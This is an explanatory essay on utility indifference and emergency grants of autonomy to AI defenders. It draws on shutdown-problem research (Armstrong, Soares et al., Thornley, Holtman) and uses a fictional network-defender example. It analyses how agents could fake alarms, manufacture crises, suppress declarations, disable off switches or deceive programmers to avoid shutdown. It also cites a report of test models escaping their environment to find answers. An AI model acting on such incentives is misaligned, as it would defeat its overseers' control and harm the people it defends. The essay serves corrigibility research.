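# Utility indifference applied to emergency grants of AI autonomy

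## Emergency grants and the incentive they create

An emergency grant of autonomy lets an AI system take otherwise forbidden actions for as long as a declared emergency lasts. The usual candidate is a defensive system, such as an AI agent that guards a computer network. Normally the agent must ask a person before it disconnects a machine or searches someone's files. During a serious attack, it may do either immediately, on its own judgment. Because an emergency declaration gives the agent these powers, the agent may have a reason to cause one. Utility indifference is a proposed way to remove that reason. It changes the numbers by which the agent ranks outcomes so that the agent gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely. Researchers first devised it for shutdown buttons, where the event is a person pressing the button.

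### Why a defender might need wider powers

A defender that follows rules may lose to an attacker that has none. An incident in July 2026 illustrates this worry. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems, working without a person directing each step. The company had more than 17,000 of the agent's actions to analyse, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, and it first tried commercial AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and that the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The attacker was not bound by any usage policy. The company finished the work on its own machines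 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

The case supports only a fairly modest conclusion, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion even though the filters slowed its response. The permission it lacked, to have a model read attack code, is much narrower than a general licence to act. The attack also illustrates the risk of loosening limits. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that OpenAI traced the activity to its own models, which it was testing with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The models broke out of the test environment and looked for the test's answers elsewhere.

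*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* makes a more general argument for strong defenders. Its rough claim is that a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned systems it defends against. But an agent can be capable of taking over a compromised server without being authorized to do it. Emergency grants rely on this distinction. The developer builds a capable defender but doesn't allow it to use most of its capabilities outside emergencies.

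Defenders can also get access to capable models without an emergency grant. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most cyber-capable models to vetted users, according to SC Media, so access depends on who is asking and not on whether there is an emergency. Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. Neither arrangement involves an emergency declaration that an agent could exploit, so the incentive problem does not arise where one of them is enough.

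They may not be enough when the emergency is large. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts below the level of the great powers. They argue that in a long war, a state short of capable staff may hand intelligence, coordination and decision-making to AI systems, which would give a misaligned system more information and autonomy to pursue hidden aims. They call this part of their analysis the most speculative, and add that the effect could shrink or even reverse if the AI supports human decision-makers instead of replacing them. If they are right about the pressure to delegate, however, officials will grant emergency powers whether or not any rule provides for them, which is some reason to settle the terms beforehand.

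### The dispute over emergency exceptions

People who write about AI rules disagree over whether to include such exceptions at all. These rules are mainly specifications, which set out how a developer's models should behave, and scaling policies, which commit the developer to safeguards as its models become more capable. Some take the US Constitution as a model for exceptions because it lets the president do unusual things in unusual times. They cite the pardon, especially that of Richard Nixon, as a strange but targeted departure from the ordinary course of justice. They distinguish it from a state of emergency, which widens executive power across the board, and wonder how much room AI rules should leave for targeted exceptions.

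Critics think this draws the wrong lesson. A president would like freedom of action when events turn strange, but people designing a system to contain a president should want to restrict that freedom, since suspending the law in the name of an emergency is a standard step from democracy to dictatorship. Specifications and scaling policies likewise exist to contain models and the companies that build them. Strange events are almost certain in the development of AI, the critics argue, so an exception for them would apply so often that the rule would have little effect. They do not accept the pardon as a targeted case either. The Constitution requires no emergency before a president pardons someone, and in their view presidents have often used the power for friends and allies. They still prefer the pardon to an arrangement that lets a president gain power by declaring an emergency.

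AI companies have written themselves exceptions with a somewhat similar structure. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, reproduces a footnote on what happens if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a dangerous-capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation GovAI, examines the idea that a company may then relax its own safeguards without raising the total risk. GovAI points out that a company can hardly evaluate a competitor's model and protections from outside, so it may wrongly conclude that the exception applies. The company making this judgment also escapes a burdensome rule if it decides that the exception applies. Anthropic has since replaced the policy with a new version, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that commits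 the company to certain protections whatever its competitors do, including those for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models contains a short list of hard constraints that apply regardless of instructions or arguments. One of them forbids Claude to clearly and substantially undermine the company's ability to oversee and correct its models. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even where doing so would stop someone else's much more dangerous bioweapons attack, and it accepts this for the sake of predictability. It also wants Claude to become more suspicious when presented with a persuasive case for crossing one of these lines, which is a sensible defence against invented emergencies. Claude's autonomy is meant to grow as trust grows, so any increase depends on evidence about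 the model rather than the urgency of a situation.

GARP's *Who may command* (2026), from an association of risk professionals, requires renewed authorisation for any change in a system's degree of autonomy and forbids the system to expand its own jurisdiction. An emergency grant can meet that standard if an accountable person declares the emergency, but probably not if it relies on an automatic alarm that the system can influence.

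A further objection is that an emergency grant expands an AI's permissions when earlier tests are least informative. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes permissions that expand and contract with current evidence that the agent's authority is justified, under a ceiling set by the person or organisation it works for. In one of the paper's examples, a severe market disruption invalidates the assumptions under which people evaluated a trading agent. Its authority then contracts from trading on its own to smaller positions, human approval or recommendations only. Anyone who wants an emergency grant has to argue that the harm from restricting the defender outweighs the risk of expanding its permissions on weaker evidence, and the answer will differ from one kind of emergency to another.

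### Condition, declaration and grant

The constitutional example combines three things that need separate names. The *emergency condition* is the situation that would justify wider powers, such as an ongoing serious attack. The *declaration* is the signal that unlocks those powers, such as an official's order or an automatic alarm. The *grant* is the larger set of actions the agent may take after a declaration.

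An agent receives emergency powers when an emergency is declared, whether or not one exists. A false alarm therefore grants the powers, while a real emergency that goes undeclared does not. This gives the agent two ways to get them. It can bring about a false declaration by feeding false data to the alarm or misleading the official. It can also cause a real emergency, or let one happen, and wait for it to be declared.

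"Larger" also needs a definition, which Shajari's formal treatment of permissions supplies. One set of permissions is no wider than another if it is no more permissive in any respect, which implies that the second set allows every request the first allows. If a rule lets the defender disconnect machines but stops it from reading logs, it widens one permission and narrows another, so the old and new sets are not comparable. In what follows, a grant is a true expansion, meaning that everything permissible before the declaration remains permissible.

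Whether an agent has an incentive depends on how it ranks outcomes. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is given the action. The agents in this analysis pick the action with the highest expected utility, and saying that such an agent "wants" something means only that its choices follow this rule. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, notes that any argument from incentives requires the AI to behave approximately as this model describes. It hypothesises that the model generally suits the most dangerous systems, because those would pursue bad outcomes intelligently. How well the model describes the AI agents companies now train is a separate, empirical question.

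### A network defender

The following example and its figures are fictional. An AI agent defends an organisation's network and receives a score at the end of each day, which is its utility for that day. Under normal limits, it needs approval for drastic steps. With wider powers, it may disconnect machines, change access rights and inspect private traffic without asking.

| | Normal limits | Wider powers |
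|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 80 | 90 |
| Day with an attack | 20 | 60 |

Attacks happen on 10% of days. Without interference, the alarm produces a declaration on every day with an attack and on no other day.

An agent that leaves the alarm alone works under normal limits on quiet days and with wider powers during attacks. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78. Without the emergency rule, it would be 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74. The rule therefore raises an honest agent's expected utility by 4 points a day, entirely through better defence under attack, as its designers intended.

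Now suppose the agent fakes an alarm every day, losing 2 points of utility to effort and risk. It sets up the fake before it knows whether there will be an attack, so it loses the 2 points on attack days as well. It then has wider powers all the time, and its expected utility is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 − 2 = 85, which is 7 points more than it gets by being honest. It would keep faking alarms as long as doing so lost it less than 9 points.

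These are the agent's utilities, and the organisation must rank some of the outcomes differently. If the organisation also thought a quiet day better with wider powers, it would grant them permanently, and the agent would have no reason to fake an emergency. Suppose the agent's score counts weaknesses closed and suspicious traffic caught. Disconnecting people's computers on a whim raises that score, which leaves out the working hours and privacy people lose. The extra 10 points on a quiet day are what the agent can gain at other people's expense once nobody has to approve its actions.

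### Why the incentive points towards the declaration

In both rows of the table the right-hand figure is the higher one. That part of the example is not an arbitrary choice. Call the normal set of actions N and the wider set W, where W contains everything in N. Fix the agent's utility function and the facts of the day. The value of a set of actions is the expected utility of the best action in it. The best action in N is also in W, so W can offer at least as much:

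value of W ≥ value of N.

W is worth strictly more to the agent than N if at least one newly permitted action is better than every action in N. Otherwise the two are worth the same. So a grant can make the agent better off but never worse off.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The agent must be free to ignore the new powers, which it is not if the declaration also brings duties. Its estimates must be good enough that it doesn't harm itself by using them. The declaration must also change nothing except the agent's permissions. If a declaration brings closer monitoring, or if an attacker who learns of the defender's new powers provokes it into disconnecting half the network, the agent may prefer not to have the powers. Designers could deliberately attach disadvantages to every declaration, but this would discourage true alarms as well as false ones.

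A shutdown button usually creates the opposite incentive. Pressing it leaves the agent roughly one option, which is to stop. By the same reasoning, the smaller set of options is rarely worth more, so an agent with almost any goal does better if nobody presses the button. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) states that an agent that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable its off switch, unless the human holding the switch is perfectly rational.

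In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved the First Theorem, which concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. Compared with leaving the button alone, trying to prevent the press makes it less likely, and trying to cause it makes it more likely. The agent's choice changes only the chance of a press, not what would follow if the button were pressed or if it were not. By the theorem, an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers the pressed outcome will reliably try to cause it.

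The theorem has six conditions, most of them mild. They concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over possible courses of events.

- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what other options are available.
- It looks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would choose or get next and valuing its present options accordingly.
- It does not care, in itself, whether it tried to manipulate the button.
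- Shifting probability between two prospects it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

In the proof, each of the three options amounts to a mixture of the pressed and unpressed outcomes. By the last condition, the agent prefers the mixture with more of the outcome it likes better, and one of the two kinds of interference always gives more of that outcome than restraint does.

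The theorem can be applied to emergency grants by replacing the press with a declaration. A press ends the agent's activity, whereas the agent goes on choosing after a declaration, but the look-ahead condition handles this difference because the agent predicts its own later choices in both cases. Which outcome the agent prefers depends on the comparison of N and W, not on Thornley's theorem alone. On a day that the defender knows to be quiet, a declaration is worth 90 to it and no declaration is worth 80, so it would reliably try to cause a declaration if it lost nothing by interfering.

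In the example, the defender has to give something up to interfere, which the First Theorem does not account for. Under Thornley's Third Theorem, even a minimally patient agent will sometimes give up some of its goal now to manipulate the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. Simple subtraction is enough to show why the defender interferes, since it gives up 2 to gain 10.

### False alarms and real attacks

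The result depends on holding the facts fixed, and only a fake alarm does that. A fake alarm changes the signal but leaves the day quiet, so the agent moves from 80 to 90. A real attack changes both the signal and the day, and the agent moves from 80 to 60 because the wider powers only partly make up for the attack. The agent therefore has a reason to fake an alarm. Even if it could not fake the signal, it would have no reason to provoke an attack to trigger it.

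However, the emergency rule weakens the AI's incentive to prevent attacks. Without the rule, stopping an attack before it starts raises the value of the day from 20 to 80, a gain of 60. With the rule, it raises the value from 60 to 80, a gain of 20. The AI still has an incentive to prevent attacks, but it is a third as large.

Other utility functions would reverse this result. Suppose the organisation adds a bonus for every attack the agent repels with its wider powers. Once the bonus exceeds 20 points, a day with an attack is worth more than a quiet day without a fake alarm. Between 20 and 28 points, the agent still does best by faking an alarm on a quiet day, which is worth 90 − 2 = 88. If the organisation then makes the alarm impossible to fake, the agent has a reason to provoke real attacks instead. Above 28 points, a real attack is better for the agent than a fake alarm, assuming it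 loses no points by inviting the attack. A secure alarm is therefore good protection only against an agent that ranks a real emergency below a normal day.

The same reversal can happen without a bonus. If the damage falls mostly on things that the agent's score ignores, such as another organisation's network, an attack day with wider powers may be worth nearly as much to the agent as a quiet day with the same powers. An agent that seeks the powers for its own purposes may also care little whether an attack happens. *AI manufactured crisis*, a short forum post, describes a rogue AI of this kind. It creates or amplifies a crisis, through disinformation or by inflaming existing divisions, and presents itself as the only solution so that frightened people give it more autonomy. The post offers no method for removing the motive.

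A search in December 2026 found no published work that applies utility indifference to emergency grants, so this section derives the application from the network defender example, using results from research on shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which studies agents that learn what a person wants by interacting with them, states the method as originally applied to shutdown: an agent that shuts down should receive the reward it would have expected had it not shut down. The corresponding amount for declaring an emergency is harder to settle, because a true alarm leaves the defender 20 points below an ordinary quiet day and a false alarm leaves it 10 points above.

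## Compensating the agent for the average case without an emergency

Designers can set the amount by estimating the utility the agent expects on days without an emergency declaration, then adjusting its utility after a declaration until the two expectations are equal. This *average compensation* removes the agent's reason to fake alarms, but it also makes the agent plan as if no declaration will ever come. Planning that way does little harm in an agent with a shutdown button, but a defender that does so neglects a large part of its job.

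### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a detonator who will destroy it at any sign of defection. The threat alone achieves little, because a capable AI that means to defect will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, seizing the detonator would gain it nothing and add steps that could go wrong. Armstrong concludes that the AI would most likely defect without touching the detonator, so the person could still use it.

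Designers could produce this indifference directly by finding the utility of a successful defection and assigning the same utility to destruction. But if they knew that utility, they would do better to lower it until the AI never defected. Armstrong's construction is for utility functions that designers can change but that are too complicated for them to understand.

Let X be a chance event with two results, 1 and 0, and suppose the explosives almost certainly go off if X = 1. Armstrong sorts possible worlds, meaning complete courses of events, into groups. Two worlds belong to the same group if their histories are identical up to X. Each group E then splits into E1, the worlds where X = 1, and E0, the worlds where X = 0. Write U(E1) and U(E0) for the average utility of each half, weighted by probability. The new utility function v equals the old one, u, everywhere except in E1, where

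v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

If the worlds in E1 average 30 and those in E0 average 50, the correction adds 20 to every world in E1, so both halves average 50. This works for any numbers, because the average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0). Since all the worlds in E1 move by the same amount, the agent still ranks them the same way. Shifting probability from one half of a group to the other no longer changes the agent's expected utility, so until X happens it makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X = 1. *Proper value learning through indifference*, a forum post on the method, likens the correction to a payment in utility instead of money.

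Armstrong also proves that the equality still holds when several groups are merged into one, so designers who have only a crude version of the utility function can check the two averages for whatever groups they can tell apart. This proof requires X to be independent of everything that came before it, and Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays constant. An emergency declaration cannot be independent in this way, because it is supposed to depend on what has just happened, which the agent may have helped cause.

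*Utility indifference*, an article from the AI alignment website Arbital, calls Armstrong's report the first technical proposal for any part of *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction from one's makers. It says the report posed the problem clearly but did not solve it.

### Why a fixed payment fails

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, study a variation of the technique in a model where the agent can influence the event. Their variation modifies the version in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which adapts the 2010 idea. In the model, the agent takes a first action, a1, which may affect how likely the programmers are to press the shutdown button. It then observes whether they have pressed it and takes a second action, a2.

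The programmers have two utility functions. UN describes normal operation and may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. US rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
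4. U gives it a reason to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises UN.

The obvious combination uses UN if nobody presses the button and US, which gives a fixed score for shutting down, if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that a badly chosen score gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 points, shutting down is worth 40, and the chance of a press is 50%. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 70 points. If deceiving the programmers cuts the chance of a press to 10% but lowers normal utility by 5 points, the agent that deceives them expects 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5. By Theorem 1, whenever an action of this kind exists, the agent will take it if the shutdown score is below some threshold. By Theorem 2, if the score is too high, the agent sacrifices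 normal utility to make a press more likely. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers would press it.

These theorems cover cases where interfering has some downside for the agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates Thornley's result that, when there is no downside, a preference in either direction is enough for the agent to interfere reliably. The two outcomes must therefore be worth exactly the same to the agent, or differ by too little to outweigh the downside of interfering. Soares and colleagues can achieve this in their simplest model by setting the shutdown score to the highest score the agent could get with the button unpressed. They do not expect the balance to last in a richer model. An agent that starts out indifferent and wins the lottery then has a reason to prevent its shutdown, and one that suffers a loss may have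 a reason to cause it.

A fixed deduction for every declaration raises the same difficulty for the network defender, although a deduction of 10 points would work with the figures in the example. An agent that faked an alarm every day would get 85 − 10 = 75 points a day. An honest agent would get 78 − 1 = 77, because one day in ten has a true alarm and the deduction therefore averages 1 point a day. During an attack, the agent would still prefer to declare an emergency and get 60 − 10 = 50 points than to fight under normal limits and get 20.

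Suppose that on one quiet day the wider powers are worth 60 extra points to the agent instead of 10, perhaps because private traffic contains a lot that raises its score. To stop the agent from faking an alarm that day, the deduction must be at least 58. But with any deduction above 40, the agent would rather suppress a true alarm than receive one, so no fixed deduction can prevent both the faking and the suppression.

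### The adjustment and its consequences

The remedy is to let the payment depend on what the agent has done. Soares and colleagues define U as UN if nobody presses the button, and as US + f(a1) if somebody does. They choose f so that, for every first action, both cases have the same expected utility:

E[UN | no press; a1] = E[US | press; a1] + f(a1).

Here E[UN | no press; a1] means the expected value of UN after the first action a1, counting only the cases without a press. Rearranging gives

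f(a1) = E[UN | no press; a1] − E[US | press; a1].

The first term compensates the agent for the utility it would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second term subtracts the utility it expects after a press, so it has no reason to cause one. In a longer sequence of actions and observations, the agent needs such an adjustment for every partial history.

By the time the agent chooses a2, its first action is in the past, so f(a1) is a constant. Adding a constant to every option doesn't change which one is best, so after a press the agent picks the a2 with the highest US. This is Theorem 3: once the agent observes a press, it acts like an agent whose only utility function is US. It also means the definition of f isn't circular, even though f depends on what the agent expects after a press, which depends on its second action, which depends on U, which contains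 f.

Theorem 4 follows from the equality. If both cases have the same expected utility, it doesn't matter how likely each of them is, and the overall value of a first action is

E[U; a1] = E[UN | no press; a1].

The agent won't give up any of this quantity just to change the chance that someone will press the button. By Theorem 5, it chooses its first action exactly as a UN-maximiser would if it believed nobody would press the button.

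*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game. A gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the gambler keeps. Before the toss, the attendant tops up the blue box to match the red one. The gambler should put the whole $100 in the red box, since any money put in the blue box is wasted. The gambler then has no reason to tamper with the coin, and plays as if the red box were certain to come up.

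The agent therefore meets the first requirement, and the fifth on a suitable reading. It fails the fourth because it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to keep its successors obedient. It doesn't fully meet the second and third, since it can still gain by *managing the news*, or arranging for a press to follow bad outcomes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a modification, applicable to any goal, that meets the first three requirements and the fifth, with an extension for the fourth. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five across a class of decision problems in which the agent's options include shutting down and overwriting its own rewards.

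### From a press to a declaration

Applying the formula to an emergency grant takes one change. A shutdown button switches the agent from one utility function to another, whereas a declaration leaves its utility function u alone and widens the set of actions it may take. So u replaces both UN and US:

f(a1) = E[u | no declaration; a1] − E[u | declaration; a1].

For the network defender, a1 is what it does at the start of the day, before it knows whether there will be an attack. Then an emergency is declared or it isn't, and the agent works under the corresponding limits for the rest of the day. By the reasoning of Theorem 3, the adjustment does not affect how the agent uses the wider powers. It fights a real attack as well as it can, but if there is a false alarm, it also disconnects people's computers as freely as it would have without compensation.

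By Theorem 4, the value of a first action is now the agent's expected utility given that no declaration comes. If the defender leaves the alarm alone, every day without a declaration is a quiet day under normal limits, so honest conduct is worth 80. On days with an attack, the defender scores 60 and receives 20 points of compensation.

Suppose the agent can instead try to fake an alarm, which loses it the usual 2 points, and that the attempt succeeds half the time. Without compensation, the agent makes the attempt because it is worth 80.5 points, while honesty is worth 78. With compensation, only the days without a declaration count. Those are the quiet days on which the attempt failed, and they are worth 80 − 2 = 78 points. The successful fakes earn 88 points each, but they raise the average for days with a declaration to about 82.5, so the adjustment becomes a deduction of about 4.5. The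 agent loses 2 points by trying and gains nothing, so it stops faking alarms.

The agent still does not avoid false alarms, however. Suppose an oversensitive sensor saves the agent half a point of work on a quiet day but sets off a false alarm on half of all quiet days. A day without a declaration is then worth 80.5, so the agent installs the sensor. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found a similar effect in simulations of an agent that runs a car factory and has a button that people can press to stop it making petrol cars. Unlike with the 2015 formula, the agent computes Holtman's correction at the moment of the press, but this correction also makes it indifferent to the button. The agent left the button alone when interfering with it would have lowered that step's car production by 1%, and pressed or disabled it when interfering raised production by 1%. Holtman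 recommends that designers deal with such cases by making interference lower the agent's utility, which indifference does not do by itself.

### The loss of prevention and preparation

The agent's calculation excludes days with an attack, along with the declarations that accompany them. Two sensible precautions illustrate the effect. Patching the network's software lowers the agent's score by 1 point a day and cuts the share of days with an attack from 10% to 2%. Preparing for attacks, by rehearsing and keeping clean backups, also lowers the score by 1 point a day, but raises the score during an attack from 60 to 75 when the agent has wider powers.

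| First action | Value without compensation | Value with average compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarm alone | 78 | 80 |
| Try to fake an alarm | 80.5 | 78 |
| Patch | 78.6 | 79 |
| Prepare | 78.5 | 79 |

Without compensation, patching is worth 0.98 × 79 + 0.02 × 59 = 78.6 points, and preparing is worth 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 74 = 78.5. Both beat the 78 points the agent gets by leaving the alarm alone. With average compensation, only days without an emergency affect the agent's choice. Patching and preparing each lower its score by a point on those days, so the agent refuses both.

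The compensation works like full insurance. An attack lowers the defender's score by 20 points and the adjustment adds 20 back, so the agent has no reason to prevent attacks. The emergency rule had already weakened this motive, reducing what the agent would give up for the patches from as much as 4.8 points a day to 1.6. Average compensation reduces it to zero. The agent also has no reason to prepare for an emergency, because when preparation raises the score after a declaration by 15 points, the adjustment falls by 15. Arbital traces this to the minus sign in the formula.

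The agent will also increase the risk of an attack if that makes days without an attack slightly better. Suppose that leaving a remote-access service open saves it half a point a day but raises the chance of an attack from 10% to 50%. Without compensation, leaving the service open would be worth only 70.5, and the agent would close it. Compensation raises that value to 80.5, so the agent leaves the service open.

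The example so far assumes that the alarm catches every attack. If it misses some, the days without a declaration include attacks that the agent has to fight under normal limits, so it has some reason to prevent them. The alarm has to miss about one attack in five before patching is worth a point again, at 78.76 against 78.70. A more reliable alarm therefore gives the agent less reason to prevent attacks.

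The agent in Holtman's factory simulations neglects preparation in the same way. In one simulation, an outside process was going to disable the factory's ability to make electric cars, which it would need after the press. An uncorrected agent stopped the process early on by giving up a single car, but the corrected agent did not and later stood idle. In another run, the corrected agent interrupted production just before the press to build a better petrol-car line, which it never used. The agent could predict exactly when the press would come, but did not take this into account when investing.

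Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behaviour *effective disbelief* and list it among the things designers may want. They compare an agent that is certain a coin will land tails with one that gets a constant reward whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, since the second agent loses nothing when it is wrong. They prove that the two behave identically if the event is *unriggable*, meaning the agent cannot change its probability. A constant reward is not enough for an event the agent can influence, which is why the 2015 formula adjusts the compensation to the first action. The resulting disbelief is the same, so a defender under average compensation bets against every declared emergency.

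With a shutdown button, that bet is often acceptable, because the programmers mainly need the agent to stop after a press and to get on with its work until then. But Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count it as a limitation that a utility-indifferent agent is "effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur" and does not prepare for one. In an example from *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an AI that coordinates a fleet of drones would give up nothing in advance to make sure that they could land safely before it shut down. The bet is much worse for a defender, because an organisation grants it wider powers so that it can do well in an emergency, and how well it does depends heavily on what it did beforehand.

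Average compensation may not benefit the organisation overall. Of the options described here, an uncompensated defender does best by patching the network and faking an alarm every day, which earns it 86.4 points. The organisation then suffers attacks on 2% of days, and the defender has permanent emergency powers. With average compensation, the defender doesn't fake alarms, but the organisation suffers attacks on 10% of days. An organisation that mainly fears misuse of the powers might accept this trade-off, but one that adopted the emergency rule to limit damage from attacks probably would not.

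Designers can restore some of the lost motives. Holtman adds a large penalty that applies whenever the agent could no longer reach a minimum level of performance after a press, and with this penalty the simulated agent gave up the car. A similar penalty would give the defender a reason to stay ready for an attack, but not to reduce the number of attacks. A bonus of more than 1 point a day for patching would restore the motive to patch. But the designers would then have to identify each useful precaution and choose a reward or penalty for it, which removes much of the appeal of a method meant to work without their understanding the agent's utility function. It may be simpler to give patching and preparation to people, or to another system that receives no compensation.

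### When a declaration is certain

The formula works only if there is some chance that no declaration comes. If a fake alarm always works and the agent fakes one every day, there are no days without a declaration, so E[u | no declaration; a1] becomes zero divided by zero. Armstrong noticed this problem in 2010 and warned that it could cause errors, depending on how the designers implement the utility function. Carey and Everitt's result on utility indifference explicitly assumes that both possible instructions have a probability above zero, whatever the agent does.

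An honest agent can run into the same problem. If the alarm is completely reliable and the agent sees an attack begin before the alarm detects it, the agent knows that a declaration will follow. Holtman's simulated agent predicts its world perfectly and routinely made such predictions. When Holtman had the simulator replace the undefined value with zero, the agent went back to lobbying people to delay the button press. Holtman judged that no other constant would have restored the balance.

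For the defender, a constant above 80 would reward the agent for making a fake alarm certain. A constant well below 20 would give the agent a reason to damage the alarm during an attack so that it might fail, because a day with an attack and no declaration is worth 20. A constant between 20 and 80 would discourage both, but it would be another fixed amount, safe only as long as the figures stayed the same.

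A better repair is to withhold a small share of declarations at random, say one in a thousand. An agent that fakes an alarm every day then still has some days without a declaration. Attacks occur on those days at the usual rate, so their average value is 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 18 = 72, far below the roughly 80 it gets by being honest. An agent that sees an attack coming also has a defined value to maximise, although it prepares to fight under normal limits, as if this were the one time in a thousand. The organisation must accept that the agent will not get wider powers in one real emergency in a thousand, and it must keep the agent away from the randomising device.

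## Raising the alarm after bad news

Average compensation removes the agent's reason to change how often emergencies are declared, but the agent can still influence which days they are declared on. If emergencies are declared on its worst days, those days drop out of its calculation and the remaining days look better. This way of managing the news gives a defender a reason to set off false alarms that it would not set off without compensation.

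### A coin and a mechanical arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem using an agent that has a shutdown button and gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if tails. The agent can either watch the coin or first build a tiny arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Under average compensation, the agent values each action at the utility it expects to get if the button stays unpressed.

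- If the agent only watches, an unpressed button reveals nothing about the coin, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 utils.
- If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10 utils.

The agent therefore builds the arm, and would give up almost 5 utils to do so. The coin still lands tails half the time, but with the arm in place, the unpressed cases are all heads. The compensation raises the average for the pressed cases to the average for the unpressed ones, so when the coin lands tails, the agent shuts down and is credited with 10 utils, as if it had won.

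This is consistent with the theorem that the agent gives up nothing just to change the chance of a press. The useful arm is valuable to the agent because it links the press to tails, so an arm that pressed the button at random would be worth nothing to it.

The agent must make this arrangement before it learns the result. In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum discussion of Armstrong's method, one participant imagines being indifferent to death and considering a lottery. A player has a 99% chance of losing 1 util and a 1% chance of winning 99, so playing is worth 0 on average, the same as not playing. But a player who arranges to die after losing counts only the outcome in which the ticket wins, and so values the plan at 99. After losing, the player has no reason to die, but the arrangement is already in place.

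The odds of winning make no difference to this reasoning. An agent could buy a ticket with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance and build a device that presses its shutdown button unless the ticket wins. It would value this plan as if the jackpot were certain. The agent acts as if it could bring about any event, however unlikely, by making sure its button gets pressed if the event doesn't occur. Researchers call this imaginary power an *infinite improbability drive*, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might take wild gambles and cause its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

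### Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory

The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis (1988), whose essay *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, accuses the best-known form of decision theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". That form, now called *evidential decision theory*, rates an act by how strongly it indicates good outcomes. Lewis preferred *causal decision theory*, which rates an act by how far it can be expected to bring about good outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls these qualities auspiciousness and efficacy, and holds that an agent should choose the efficacious act when they conflict. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* describes the complaint as being about acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would.

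The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer affect what is in the boxes.

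In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis's charge but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because some theories that don't recommend managing the news also recommend taking one box. Their own example is closer to a rigged alarm. Captors toss a coin to decide whether to free or torture a prisoner, who then sees a light in each of two rounds, green for freedom and red for torture. The light is 90% accurate. After seeing red, the prisoner can pay $1 to make any later light red too. The prisoner forgets each round once it is over, and is sure to make the same choice whenever the light is red.

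If the prisoner is someone who pays, a red light is weaker evidence of torture, because the light may be the rigged one. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying, although the money cannot affect the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this calculation depends on a disputed view of how people should reason when they may have lost their memory.

The agent with the mechanical arm behaves somewhat like this prisoner, and Soares and colleagues note the resemblance to evidential decision theory. But the agent can know that the arm has no influence on the coin. Building the arm increases the agent's compensation, because the designers tied the compensation to the average over unpressed cases. An agent that strictly followed causal decision theory and had the same utility function would also build the arm.

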